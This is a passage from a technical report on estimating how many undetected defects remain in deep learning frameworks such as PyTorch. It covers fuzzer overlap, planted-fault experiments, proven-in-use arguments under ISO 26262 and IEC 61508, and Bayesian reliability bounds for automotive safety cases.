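|---|---|---|
| NeuRI | Builds networks from rules it infers about each operation | 12 |
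| WhiteFox | Uses a language model to analyse the optimiser's code and write tests for it | 12 |
| DeepConstr | Uses a language model to work out which inputs each operation accepts | 6 |
| Opera | Reuses tests written for deep learning libraries | 4 |
| NNSmith | Builds networks from predefined rules | 4 |
| All five together | | 26 of 77 |

Li and colleagues do not estimate a total from these counts, so the following calculations are not theirs. In the equation for several fuzzers, *D* is 26 and the *n* values are 12, 12, 6, 4 and 4. Both sides are about 0.316 when *N* is 38, so the method predicts that the five tools missed 12 bugs. They actually missed 51. Using 12 instead of 51 in Bishop and Bloomfield's bound would give a failure probability about four times too low.

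The Lincoln-Petersen estimate for NeuRI and WhiteFox depends on how many bugs both tools found. Each found 12, and according to Li and colleagues, seven of each tool's bugs seem to have been found by no other tool, so the two can share at most five. They must share at least one, because otherwise their 24 bugs would leave only two for the other three tools, each of which also found at least one bug that no other tool did.

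| Bugs shared by NeuRI and WhiteFox | Estimated total |
|---|---|
| 1 | 144 |
| 2 | 72 |
| 3 | 48 |
| 4 | 36 |
| 5 | 29 |

This range includes the true total of 77, but it is so wide that this is hardly a success. Chao's bound is just as sensitive. It would give a total of at least 40 if 17 bugs were on only one list and eight were on two, but at least 66 if 20 were on only one list and four were on two. Other divisions consistent with the totals give well over 100, or no finite value.

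### Why the five tools missed the same bugs

The five-tool estimate is too low because some kinds of bug are hard for all five tools.

| Type of bug | In benchmark | Found by at least one tool |
|---|---|---|
| Operator-related | 33 | 17 |
| Memory-related | 22 | 6 |
| Graph-related | 15 | 0 |
| Other | 7 | 3 |

Graph-related bugs arise when the compiler turns the Python program into a graph of operations. Eleven of the 15 need features that the tools' test programs rarely contain, such as ordinary Python logic or a setting that changes what an operation does. Detecting the other four requires a different oracle. The tools' differential tests run each compiled network only once. Li and colleagues describe a bug that this procedure would miss because the first run gives the correct answer. The model should return the next entry of the list 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 each time it runs, but the compiled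 version returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5 because the compiler had reused an outdated graph.

Even without the graph-related bugs, the benchmark contains 62 bugs, far more than the estimated 38. The tools seemed capable of finding many of the 16 operator-related bugs they missed. Thirteen involve a single operation that at least one tool had tested, but only certain parameters or extreme values trigger them. Most of the memory-related bugs that the tools missed occur when a program changes a tensor through a second name for the same memory. The tools had tested nearly all the operations involved, but not the unusual ways of creating the second name.

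Li and colleagues then built their own tool, AlignGuard, around these patterns. One language model reads an old bug report, its fix and the team's notes on that type of bug, and writes rules for changing a test. A smaller model applies the rules to 341 working tests from PyTorch's own collection. AlignGuard found 23 new bugs in what was then the latest version of PyTorch. Twelve were memory-related, seven operator-related and three graph-related, and one concerned numerical precision. PyTorch's developers confirmed all 23 and gave 14 high priority.

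The 23 bugs can't be added to the 77, since some of them may not have existed in the earlier releases. But they show that the benchmark doesn't include all of the compiler's bugs. It contains only bugs that somebody reported and developers then fixed, so an estimate of exactly 77 would still have been too low for the compiler as a whole.

### Users as a second search

Users' reports can serve as one of the two lists in a Lincoln-Petersen estimate. The five tools found 26 of the 77 reported bugs, or about a third. If they also found a third of the unreported ones, the total number of bugs is about three times the number of distinct bugs the tools found, inside and outside the benchmark. If the tools found 60 distinct bugs, for example, the estimated total would be 77 × 60/26, or about 178, and both the tools and the users would have missed about 67 of them.

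The 60 is invented. Li and colleagues did not report the tools' other finds, because without a patch they could not easily tell which failures came from the same bug. Users are unlikely to notice a small numerical error, and fuzzers allow for rounding, so both may miss the same bugs, which would make the estimate too low. But fuzzers and users also tend to test different things, which would make it too high.

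Results from two older fuzzers suggest how different their finds can be. *Free Lunch for Testing* (2022) reports that FreeFuzz found 49 bugs in PyTorch and TensorFlow, 38 of which developers had confirmed as new. *Fuzzing Deep-Learning Libraries via Automated Relational API Inference* (2022) reports that its successor, DeepREL, found 162, with 106 confirmed as new. But both fuzzers did poorly on bugs that users had reported.

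*Benchmarking Deep Learning Fuzzers* (Shiri Harzevili, Pham and Wang, 2023) tested FreeFuzz, DeepREL and DocTer on 627 real bugs in the two frameworks, many of them crashes or security flaws. Only 257 were in functions the fuzzers could test, and all three missed 235 of those. FreeFuzz found ten, DeepREL eight and DocTer four. Some of the misses have a simple explanation. For instance, DeepREL produced no tests for PyTorch 1.11.0, which accounted for 50 of the bugs it might have found.

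The fuzzers' counts of ten, eight and four add up to 22, which is also the number of bugs found by at least one fuzzer (257 minus 235). Taken literally, this means that no two fuzzers found the same bug. That is doubtful, since FreeFuzz and DeepREL generate inputs in the same way, and seven of FreeFuzz's finds and four of DeepREL's were in the same release, PyTorch 1.10.1. The team tested each bug in only one release, and no other release contains finds by both, so FreeFuzz and DeepREL can share at most four bugs. If they shared any, the estimated total would be between 20 (for four shared bugs) and 80 (for one), far below the 219 bugs the benchmark contains in functions that both fuzzers can test.

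An add-on the team wrote shows the effect of similar searches even more clearly. It feeds the fuzzers awkward values, mainly very large integers, which the team had collected from the benchmark's own bug reports. With it, FreeFuzz found 12 more bugs and DocTer found 14, including nine that both found. The Lincoln-Petersen estimate of the total is 12 × 14/9, or about 19, and the fuzzers had found 17 between them. The search may have been nearly complete for bugs caused by large integers, but more than 200 other bugs in the benchmark remained unfound.

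These fuzzers are now several years old. Earlier fuzzers for these libraries did not use feedback about which code a test had reached, as Qin, Naziri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Testing Deep Learning Library APIs*. Tools that share a weakness tend to miss the same bugs.

### Important bugs and duplicate bugs

A count of bugs also treats trivial and serious bugs equally. In *Deep Learning Framework Testing via Model Mutation*, Mu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared what testing tools find with what framework developers consider important. Six volunteers sorted 1,000 high-priority reports from each of PyTorch, TensorFlow and MindSpore into 21 kinds. Crashes were the largest group, and about 10% of the reports concerned inaccurate or inconsistent results.

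The team then examined four tools, CRADLE, AUDEE, LEMON and COMET, that use existing networks as tests. CRADLE runs the networks unchanged, while the others first change their layers, weights or inputs. The changed networks are called mutants, but they are test inputs, not faults planted in a framework. Each tool runs the networks on several frameworks and looks for differences. Together, the tools could detect only eight of the 21 kinds of important defect. They reported many crashes and invalid numbers, often duplicates, but rarely a difference in output.

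The oracle may partly explain this. For the newer networks in the study, Mu and colleagues flagged a difference in output only if it grew more than a thousandfold from one layer to the next. A threshold that loose misses most errors large enough to worry a safety engineer. Overall, the team found 39 different defects, of which developers confirmed 31. The team found seven of them only after improving the tests.

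Duplicates can distort any estimate based on overlap. Suppose fuzzers A and B share 12 bugs, as in the first example, but six produce such different symptoms that testers count them as separate bugs. The overlap falls to six and the estimated total doubles from 50 to 100. Mistaking two different bugs for one has the opposite effect. Shiri Harzevili and colleagues matched bugs by comparing error messages, which a silent defect does not produce. The patch test that Li and colleagues used is much better, but it works only after someone has fixed the bug. Even then the count is debatable, because two of the 26 bugs the tools found came from the same wrong setting for another compiler and are arguably one bug.

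### What low overlap can still show

The fuzzers are not independent, and nobody can remove all the duplicates from their finds. These are good reasons not to use a capture-recapture estimate as the number of residual defects in a safety argument. A low overlap is still evidence against a claim that the search is complete, whether or not the fuzzers are independent.

Suppose a compiler team had used every tool in the torch.compile experiment except WhiteFox. It would have found 19 of the 77 bugs, and WhiteFox would then have found seven more. The search by the other four tools was therefore incomplete, whatever the reason they missed those seven. This conclusion assumes only that the seven are different bugs from the 19, and the patches are reasonably good evidence that they are.

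High overlap is much weaker evidence that few bugs remain, as the add-on for large integers shows. A team that wants to claim completeness could hold back one tool that works differently from the rest and run it last. Suppose the tool finds 20 bugs, all of which the team already knows. If those 20 are a random sample of the bugs the tool can find, up to 14% of the bugs it can find could still be unknown to the team, at 95% confidence.

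## What can be learned by planting faults on purpose?

Overlaps between fuzzers are hard to interpret because nobody knows how many bugs a tool contains. Engineers can get around this by putting a known number of faults into the code themselves and counting how many a check finds. Researchers call this mutation testing and each altered version a mutant, but they use the word "mutation" for three practices:

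- changing a framework's own code, to see whether the framework's tests fail
- changing a training program, its data or a trained model, to see whether the test data expose the change
- changing a model to turn it into a new test input for a framework, as LEMON does

LEMON plants no fault, but the other two practices do.

### Estimating a total from planted faults

Error seeding uses planted faults to estimate the number of real ones. Engineers plant *S* faults, and testers who don't know where they are find *s* of them along with *n* real defects. If real defects are as easy to find as planted ones, the testers have found the same share of both, so the total number of real defects is

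*N* = *n* × *S* / *s*

If testing finds 60 of 100 planted faults and 30 real defects, the estimated total is 50 real defects, of which 20 remain. This is the Lincoln-Petersen calculation, with planted faults in place of marked fish. Chance has a modest effect on the estimate, because the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is about 0.50 to 0.70, which gives totals from 43 to 60 real defects.

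A difference in difficulty has a much larger effect. If testers find real defects at a rate of 0.2 instead of 0.6, the total is 30/0.2 = 150, and 120 remain. The formula also fails if the testers find no real defects, because it then gives a total of zero. At a rate of 0.6, three real defects would all escape with probability 0.4³, or about 0.06. At a rate of 0.2, 13 would all escape with about the same probability.

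This objection is decisive for a framework's own test suite. Maintainers normally deal with whatever makes the tests fail before a release, so the residual defects are those the suite misses. A suite could catch 60% of planted faults and none of the residual defects. Its score is better evidence about developers' future mistakes, since it estimates how many of them the tests would catch.

### How many planted faults do framework tests catch?

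The fullest measurement is a 2021 study by Jia, Zhong and Huang, *The Unit Test Quality of Deep Learning Libraries*, which planted faults in TensorFlow, Keras and Theano, an older framework. They first ran each framework's tests 20 times on the unaltered code to get a baseline and record which lines the tests execute. A mutation tool then made one small change at a time to those lines, such as replacing a plus with a minus. They ran the tests once on each altered version and counted the fault as caught if a test that had passed before now failed, crashed or hung.

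Tests missed 576 of 1,616 planted faults (36%) in files that had their own tests, and 533 of 898 (59%) in files that tests reached only through other code. These totals are sums from the results tables. The abstract gives 1,545 planted faults and the conclusion gives 1,514, with no explanation for the difference.

| Planted change | Missed in directly tested files | Missed in indirectly tested files |
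|---|---|---|
| Different arithmetic operator | 18% | 43% |
| Different logical operator | 19% | 36% |
| Different comparison | 26% | 41% |
| Number increased by 1 | 46% | 87% |
| Text altered | 54% | 81% |
| True and False swapped | 66% | 84% |
| Decorator removed | 94% | 92% |

A decorator is a line that wraps a function without changing the code inside it. In one case, deleting the decorator only removed a second name for the function. Many of the missed faults were therefore harmless, and some of the altered programs may have behaved exactly like the originals.

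The overall catch rate of 64% in directly tested files still overstates how well the tests catch silent defects. Of the 1,040 faults the tests caught there, 702 caused a crash and 27 a hang. Another 57 set off a check inside the framework's own code, which would have stopped a user's program too. The tests' own checks on results caught only the other 254. Excluding every fault that caused a crash, a hang or a failed framework check leaves 830 faults, of which the tests caught 31%.

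These rates can change error-seeding estimates considerably. If a new test campaign finds 30 real silent defects, a detection rate of 64% implies a total of 47, and a rate of 31% implies 98. Engineers who had planted only arithmetic faults would have estimated 37.

One missed fault was in the function that computes the mean squared error loss. The altered version added the correct value to the prediction before squaring, instead of subtracting it, so a perfect prediction of 3 would give a loss of 36 instead of zero. A Keras test of training ran this code and passed because it checked only the type and shape of the output. However, Jia and colleagues also quote a direct test of the same loss, which checks that six pairs of numbers give 49.5. The faulty formula would give about 100, so that test should have caught the fault. The 59% for indirectly tested files therefore seems to measure what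 indirect tests miss, and may overstate what a whole suite misses.

Other features of the experiment make the tests look better than they are. The researchers altered only Python code, although TensorFlow does its numerical work in C++, where they expect faults to be harder for the Python tests to detect. They also planted faults only in lines that the tests execute. Wang, Shrestha and colleagues report in *Automatic Unit Test Generation for Machine Learning Libraries* that the tests of five Java libraries for older kinds of machine learning caught an average of 21.3% of planted faults, but those tests ran only 34.1% of the code. If the faults were spread evenly, the tests caught about 62% of the faults in the code they ran, which is close to the 64% for the deep learning frameworks.

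### What happens to the trained model?

A fault that gets past the tests may still do no harm. A year later, in *How Do Injected Bugs Affect Deep Learning?*, Jia, Zhong and colleagues planted 1,832 faults and trained a model once with each. The model was a small network that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, in three implementations based on Theano, TensorFlow and Keras. They put the faults in the application or the framework, always on lines that run during training. Training used 10,662 reviews and ran on a single CPU thread to avoid the randomness of GPUs.

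| Result | Faulty versions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Finished normally | 1,101 | 60% |
| Crashed | 727 | 40% |
| Hung | 4 | 0.2% |

Of the 1,101 versions that finished, five gave impossible accuracies. One was 884,543, because the code multiplied by a count instead of dividing by it. Another 60 were outliers on the team's plot of accuracies, 50 low and ten high. So about 94% of the faults that produced no error message left accuracy within its usual range.

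That is not the same as leaving accuracy unchanged, and Jia and colleagues don't report how many faults did so. They compared the faulty versions as a group with the correct ones and found no significant difference once they had removed the impossible values. But a group average can barely change even when a few models become much less accurate. If 5% of the models lose ten percentage points of accuracy, the average falls by only half a point.

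A single training run can't settle the matter for an individual fault either. The team cites an earlier finding that identical training runs can differ in accuracy by around 10%. Even if the standard deviation between runs is only one percentage point, detecting a true loss of half a point takes about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1/0.5)² ≈ 63

runs each of the faulty and correct versions, for an 80% chance of success at the usual 5% significance level. Nobody will do that for 1,832 faults in a large model.

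Some faults had no effect because of the settings used. In Keras, one change sent the program down the wrong branch, but the line it ran there was identical to the correct one. With another setting, the same change might have altered the result. Other faults only slowed training, such as one that cut the batch size from 64 to 32 and raised the training time from about 60 to 100 seconds. The damaging faults tended to be in the core computation. One switched off a layer's activation function, and another raised the learning rate from 0.001 to 1.001.

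The share of versions that finished normally also depended on the kind of fault. It was 81% when the fault changed a number or a True/False value, but only 26% when it changed a test of whether an item belongs to a list. Framework tests also miss altered numbers and True/False values more often than most other changes, so the faults most likely to run silently in training are among those most likely to have passed the tests.

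Jia and colleagues say that studies of real bugs have a survival bias, because people rarely detect faults that leave a model looking normal. Planting such faults is one of the few ways to study them.

Engineers can also study masking by injecting hardware faults. In *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems*, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2024) distinguish this from injecting software faults. The usual example is a flipped bit. Flipping the lowest bit of a 32-bit floating-point weight of 0.5 changes it by about 0.00000006, which would hardly affect training, but flipping the highest exponent bit changes the weight to about 1.7 × 10^38. The share of harmless flips therefore depends heavily on which bits flip.

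That share would also be a poor estimate for software defects. A random bit flip typically happens once, and later training steps may correct it, whereas a software defect recurs every time the conditions that trigger it do. With a learning rate of 0.001, a gradient error of 0.01 moves a weight by 0.00001. The same error in the same direction at each of 100,000 steps could move the weight by 1, unless the rest of the training counteracts it.

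### Do planted faults behave like real ones?

For ordinary software, there is fairly good evidence that tests which expose planted faults also tend to expose real ones. Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, cite several studies that found this, including one at Google. They then looked for the same relationship in deep learning, using 86 real faults that they could reproduce, 67 in training programs and 19 in training data.

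The team planted faults with two tools. DeepCrime alters the training program or data, for example by mislabelling examples or lowering the learning rate, and then retrains the model. DeepMutation++ alters a trained model, such as by adding noise to its weights. For each real fault, the team trained five copies of the correct model, five of the model with the real fault and five of each DeepCrime version. For every test input, they then calculated how often the correct copy was right and the altered copy wrong, which they call the killing probability.

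Two measures compare the killing probabilities *K* of a planted and a real fault over all the test inputs:

coupling strength = Σ min(*K*planted, *K*real) / Σ *K*planted

overlap = Σ min(*K*planted, *K*real) / Σ max(*K*planted, *K*real)

Here is an invented example with three test images.

| Image | Planted fault | Real fault | Smaller value | Larger value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
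| B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| C | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Total | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The coupling strength is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, and the overlap is 0.6/2.0 = 0.3. The images that expose the planted fault mostly expose the real one too, but image C exposes only the real one. The real fault is also more than twice as easy to detect overall, so error seeding with such planted faults would overestimate the number of real faults.

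The actual results had the same pattern. For most of DeepCrime's types of change, the median coupling strength was above 0.50, with the best at about 0.60, but the median overlap was only about 0.15 to 0.25. DeepMutation++ did worse, with median overlaps below 0.20, but it needs much less computation. Earlier studies estimated that planting faults before training takes 60 to 150 times as much computation as altering a trained model.

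In a follow-up, *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning*, Ahmed and Makedonski (2026) tested whether planted faults that are hard to detect are also more realistic. They found no systematic relationship. Between about a fifth and a quarter of the planted faults were in the upper half on both measures, compared with the quarter expected if the two were unrelated. In a separate set of programs, choosing the better types of change cut the number of planted faults from 4,939 to 2,194, but the share that was both hard to detect and realistic rose only from 22.1% to 26.6%. This selection saves computing time, but it doesn't make planted faults equivalent to real ones.

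Neither study answers the question for silent framework defects. The real faults were in users' programs and data, not in the framework, and Ahmed and colleagues kept only those with an observable effect. DeepCrime likewise discards planted faults whose effect it can't detect. In some cases, accuracy stayed at 100% and a real fault appeared only in the loss. Because these methods leave out undetectable faults, they can't show how realistic such faults are.

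A framework team could plant more realistic faults by undoing old bug fixes. The 77 torch.compile bugs that Li and colleagues collected would be a good starting point. The five fuzzers found 26 of them, which is in effect the result of such a test. But somebody had already noticed these bugs, so they are probably easier to detect than the ones still in the code.

### Using the results in a safety argument

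Planted faults can provide evidence about two probabilities in the bound on undetected corrupted models, the probability of a material effect and the probability of escaping the checks. Engineers can estimate the first by planting faults in the framework, training the model and counting how often the result differs from a correct one by more than the safety argument tolerates. The 2022 experiment suggests that this probability is at least 0.06 for faults that run without an error message, since 65 of 1,101 such faults visibly affected the reported accuracy. Some of those 65 were chance results or errors in the score alone, but accuracy is a coarse measure and probably missed other changes that would matter in a car.

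Suppose there are 50 defects, each with an activation probability of 0.001 and an escape probability of 0.5. If 6% of activations are material, the bound is 0.0015, or about one job in 670. If half are material, the bound is 0.0125, or one job in 80.

Escape is easier to measure because engineers can run their own checks on the corrupted models and count how many pass. If 50 out of 100 pass, the escape probability is between about 0.40 and 0.60 at 95% confidence. If none pass, it could still be as high as 0.03. Supporting a claim that it is at most 0.01 takes about 300 corrupted models, all of which must fail the checks, and producing that many can be slow. Ahmed and Makedonski cite a case in which creating and analysing DeepCrime's faults for one small network that recognises handwritten digits took more than 123 hours. The result applies only to the checks used and to faults like the planted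 ones.

Planted faults can't show how often real jobs activate real defects, because the experimenters choose lines they know will run. Planted faults also can't show how many real defects exist. If the true number is 500 rather than 50, every bound above is ten times as high. Planted faults can still support a claim about improvement. If better checks reduce the escape probability from 0.5 to 0.05 for every kind of defect, the bound falls tenfold whatever the number of defects.

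## Does wide use of a framework show that it is safe?

Engineers have to look at real use to learn how often jobs activate real defects. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* argues that the only direct way to measure a system's reliability is to watch it run in its operational environment. Few programs get as much operational use as the main deep learning frameworks. Du, Sui and colleagues (2022) report in *An Empirical Study of Fault Triggers in Deep Learning Frameworks* that developers had built more than 36,000 applications on GitHub with TensorFlow alone by 2022.

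The strongest argument from wide use is that, with enough users, someone will probably notice even a rare defect. Suppose people run ten million jobs a year on a framework, and a defect corrupts one job in 10,000. That makes 1,000 corrupted models a year, belonging to people with different networks, data and hardware, and only one of them has to recognise the failure. If each has only a 1% chance of doing so, the probability that all 1,000 miss it is 0.99^1,000, or about 0.00004. Once someone reports the defect, the maintainers can fix it for everyone. In Du and colleagues' data, half of the reliably reproducible TensorFlow bugs were closed within about 34 days. No carmaker could test on this scale, and a framework it wrote itself would start with no history of use.

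### What the standards require

ISO 26262 covers history of use in two places, which BSI's *Road vehicles functional safety supporting processes* lists as separate processes. Clause 14 of part 8, "proven in use", concerns parts of the car, such as a brake controller that a manufacturer wants to reuse. The worked example from ISO (2012) defines the candidate, analyses what has changed, and then covers target values. For ASIL D, the target is fewer than 10^−9 observable incidents per hour at 70% confidence. Showing this takes about 1.2 billion hours without an incident, since e^(−1.2) is about 0.3.

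Tools come under clause 11, where the corresponding method is "increased confidence from use". According to Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 Essentials*, the earlier use must have had the same purpose, comparable use cases and similar operating conditions. The clause requires adequate data on the amount of use and a systematic record of malfunctions, and the argument applies only to the version in question. The clause sets no minimum number of hours or jobs. Analog Devices calls this method "proven-in-use evidence", which is confusing because a tool does not have to meet the targets in clause 14.

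Annex D of IEC 61508's part 7 gives figures for existing software, based on the 3/*n* bound for a record with no failures. A limit of 10^−8 failures per hour requires 300 million failure-free hours at 95% confidence, or 460 million at 99%. The annex calls its approach "particularly appropriate" for compilers and library modules, among other system software, which seems to support applying it to PyTorch. In a message to a system safety mailing list, *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, Ladkin (2015) argues that the annex's statement shows why the annex needs revising.

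Ladkin objects mainly to the missing conditions. In another message, *Paper on Software Reliability and the Urn Model*, he recounts anecdotes of people who show an assessor the hours from the annex's table and expect approval, although their software has been through many versions. In *Statistical Assessment of SW*, he writes that any such claim assumes that future inputs have the same distribution as past ones and that every failure is detected. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, call the annex sparse and sometimes misleading, and set out to write a replacement.

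### How well does a framework meet the conditions?

The first condition is that the version stays the same. Each PyTorch release contains thousands of commits, so one version's record of use does not simply carry over to the next. Suppose users run 40,000 jobs a month that are comparable to a carmaker's, and a new release appears every three months. Each version then collects about 120,000 comparable jobs before most users move on, and a carmaker that upgrades on release day starts with none. The carmaker can stay on an older version, which has a longer record and a longer list of known defects, but then it has to work out which of those defects affect its own jobs.

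Evidence from an earlier version has some value. Du and colleagues classed 86 of 953 TensorFlow bugs (9%) as regressions, which break something that used to work. The share was 14% for MXNet, another framework. Most of the bugs were therefore not known to result from an update, and a history of use can count as evidence for code that no update has touched. But someone has to show which code that is, and this is hard for a compiler, because a change to one optimisation can alter the code that reaches all the later ones.

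The configuration must be comparable too. One bug in PaddlePaddle, a framework from the Chinese company Baidu, gave wrong predictions when a program ran on several GPUs. A million clean jobs on single GPUs would not have been evidence that the bug was absent. But the more closely an engineer defines "comparable", the fewer jobs remain. If one job in 10,000 has the carmaker's combination of network type, number format, hardware and compiler settings, only 1,000 of ten million jobs count. The 95% bound is then 0.003, even if every failure becomes known. An engineer may also be tempted to define the configuration after reading the bug reports, in a way that excludes all the failures.

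Exposure is also hard to estimate from public figures, which count downloads and projects rather than runs. An automated build system can download a framework thousands of times without training a single network, while one installation on a large cluster can run thousands of jobs. Some of the 36,000 TensorFlow applications may have run once and others every day. A carmaker's own job logs are much smaller but can record the version, settings and hardware of every run.

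The last condition, reliable recording of failures, is the one that frameworks meet least well. Du and colleagues examined 2,285 closed TensorFlow reports labelled "bug". Only 953 described actual bugs. Another 1,025 were feature requests, build problems, duplicates and other non-bugs, and 307 contained too little information to judge. Careful reading can remove this noise but can't recover failures that nobody reported. Many people had evidently missed the silent bugs that TransFuzz found, most of which had been in PyTorch for years. In slides with the same title as the paper with Littlewood, Ladkin (2016) says that a statistical claim needs, in practice, detailed logs of operation, no failures, and no masked failures.

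The 3/*n* bound assumes that no failures have been observed, so it cannot apply to a whole framework with 953 reported bugs. It can apply only to a narrower kind of failure, such as a wrong gradient in a particular set of operations, and only if no such failure has been observed.

### Which jobs count as exposure?

Even when the number of runs is known, it can be a poor measure of exposure. How poor depends on what triggers the defects, which Du and colleagues studied in the TensorFlow reports. Those reports date from November 2015 to November 2019, so the results do not describe a current release.

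| What triggers the bug | Bugs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A definite set of conditions, which reproduces it every time | 745 | 78.2% |
| Long running, as errors or wasted memory build up | 88 | 9.2% |
| Timing, environment, order of steps or a delayed effect | 69 | 7.2% |
| Unknown | 51 | 5.4% |

Of the 69 bugs in the third row, 32 depended on timing and 22 on the environment. The share of reproducible bugs was lower in the other two frameworks, at 69% in MXNet and 73% in PaddlePaddle. All three frameworks had a higher share than the published figures for the Linux kernel (56%) and the MySQL database (57%).

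These shares probably overstate how easily the bugs can be reproduced. Maintainers tend to close a report if they can't reproduce the problem, and Du and colleagues counted many such reports as invalid. Bugs that depend on timing are more likely to be among them. More than half of the bugs in the sample caused a crash or an error message, and silent defects might have a different mix of triggers.

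Repeated runs of one script add little evidence about defects that a definite set of conditions triggers, but they can be a strong test for a race condition. If the race condition appears in 1% of runs, the probability of 1,000 runs without it is about 0.00004. This evidence applies only to the hardware used, and only if the carmaker would notice the error.

Run length matters for bugs that build up over time. Most of these bugs (74 of 88) involved memory, and users are likely to notice when memory runs out. Eight involved accumulated numerical errors, such as rounding or overflow, which could change a model's weights without stopping the job. A useful record of use would therefore give the number of different jobs, how often each ran and for how long, rather than a single total.

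Even a defect that every relevant job triggers can survive heavy use. MXNet's AdaGrad optimizer incorrectly implemented weight decay, a rule that shrinks weights during training. Du and colleagues point out that a bug of this kind occurs each time the program runs. More runs would have corrupted more models, but somebody still had to compare the code or its results with the formula to find the cause.

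### Very low failure rates

Suppose for a moment that a framework met all the conditions. There would still be a limit to what a clean record could prove. Assume that nothing is known in advance, so that every failure probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After *k* jobs without a failure, the probability that the next *m* will also succeed is

(*k* + 1) / (*k* + *m* + 1)

When *m* is close to *k*, this is about one half. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about hours of operation in their 1993 paper on ultra-high dependability. On that evidence alone, a system that has run for 10,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of running another 10,000 without failing.

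Showing with 95% confidence that an aircraft system has at most 10^−9 failures per hour takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years of non-stop flying by 1,000 aircraft. Butler and Finelli state their conclusion in the title of their 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Ladkin's slides cite both papers for the view that showing that flight controls meet the requirement would take data from a fleet's entire operating lifetime.

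A training framework can escape part of this problem, because its failures occur per job and not per hour of driving. Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* mentions the argument that one component should get about 10% of the failure rate allowed for a whole safety function. For a function with a limit of 10^−8 per hour, the framework's share would be 10^−9. If a corrupted model causes a serious accident once in a million hours, the probability of a corrupted model can be as high as

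10^−9 / 10^−6 = 0.001

and 3,000 comparable clean jobs would be enough to support that, provided that every corruption came to light. But if a corrupted model could cause an accident every 100 hours, the limit falls to 10^−7 and the number of jobs rises to 30 million. An engineer who wants to rely on a modest record therefore needs separate evidence about how much harm a corrupted model can do before someone takes it off the road.

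### Adding the assessor's beliefs

The formula for the next *m* jobs assumes that a failure probability of 0.9 is as likely as one of 0.0001, which nobody believes about PyTorch. Bayesian inference lets an assessor start from a more reasonable belief, called a prior, and update it with the record. But few assessors could justify a complete curve showing how likely each possible failure probability is.

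In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor supplies only the few beliefs that the evidence supports, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior consistent with them. For instance, Salako and Zhao consider an assessor who needs to show that a safety system's failure probability is at most 0.0001. Before any operational testing, the assessor is 75% confident that it is at most 0.00001. This confidence might come from the quality of the development process or the performance of similar systems.

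The same figures can serve for a deep learning tool and its probability of corrupting a model per job. The least favourable prior puts the 75% at exactly 0.00001, the worst value that the belief allows. It puts the other 25% only just above 0.0001, where an unacceptable tool is hardest to distinguish from an acceptable one. After *n* clean jobs, the assessor's confidence that the tool meets the target is

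*c* = 0.75 × (1 − 0.00001)^*n* / [0.75 × (1 − 0.00001)^*n* + 0.25 × (1 − 0.0001)^*n*]

After 30,000 clean jobs, the confidence rises from 0.75 to 0.98, because a bad tool would probably have failed by then.

This calculation assumes that jobs are independent. Salako and Zhao let the assessor give some probability to the possibility that successes tend to come together. In the extreme case, a bad tool either fails every time or never fails, so a clean record has a probability of 0.9999 however long it gets. The table shows how the example changes if the assessor moves part of the 25% to this case.

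| Clean jobs | Confidence with no doubt about independence | With 5% doubt | With 20% doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| 30,000 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| 100,000 | 0.99996 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| 300,000 | practically 1 | 0.43 | 0.16 |

Surprisingly, a longer clean record can reduce confidence in a tool. Even a tool that corrupts only one model in 100,000 would probably have done so at least once in 300,000 jobs. As the clean record grows, it becomes more plausible that the record could not have shown a failure. Salako and Zhao suggest that the tests may be unusually easy or that the oracle may miss failures. They found that confidence rose and then fell in the same way for three assessors who could each state a complete prior.

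The second reason describes silent defects in a framework very well, so a 5% doubt is surely too small. With a 20% doubt, wide use adds almost nothing to the assessor's initial belief.

Small doubts about independence can matter too. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, 100,000 clean runs give an upper bound of 0.000047 at 99% confidence if the runs are independent. A prior doubt of 0.35% about independence raises the bound to 0.1, more than 2,000 times as high.

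The result is better if the tool might have no relevant defects at all. The assessor's confidence then no longer falls, but levels off at

θ / (θ + (1 − *b*)φ)

where θ is the prior confidence that the tool is free of defects, *b* is the required bound and φ is the doubt about independence. For a θ of 0.7 and a φ of 0.05, the limit is about 0.93. It would be silly to claim a 70% chance that PyTorch has no defects. A carmaker that always compiles the same kind of network with the same settings might, however, have a case for saying that none of the remaining defects affects its jobs.

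A few recorded failures can also help in this model, because they rule out the possibility that the tests could never fail. For a framework, however, reports of crashes or diverging losses show only that people notice those failures. They could still miss a slightly wrong gradient.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, extend the method to the probability that a given number of future runs will all succeed. Suppose a carmaker is about to compile 46 networks and wants to be 99% sure that all will be correct. If every failure probability is equally likely in advance, it needs 4,602 jobs without a failure. Salako and Muhammad then keep only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges, divided at 0.000001 and 0.0001. Under the least favourable prior that matches those three probabilities, the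 carmaker needs 46,861 jobs, about ten times as many. If one job fails, the totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320.

These totals also bear on the claim that fast repair makes a framework safe. Salako and Muhammad cite an earlier result by Littlewood and Wright that keeping the failure in the count and assuming the repair changed nothing is more conservative than restarting the count from zero after the fix. Under that rule, a quick fix is not evidence of safety until more failure-free use follows it. Salako and Muhammad accept that, for extremely low failure rates, the assessor's initial beliefs will strongly influence the answer, so most of the assessor's effort goes into justifying those beliefs.

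### What wide use can support

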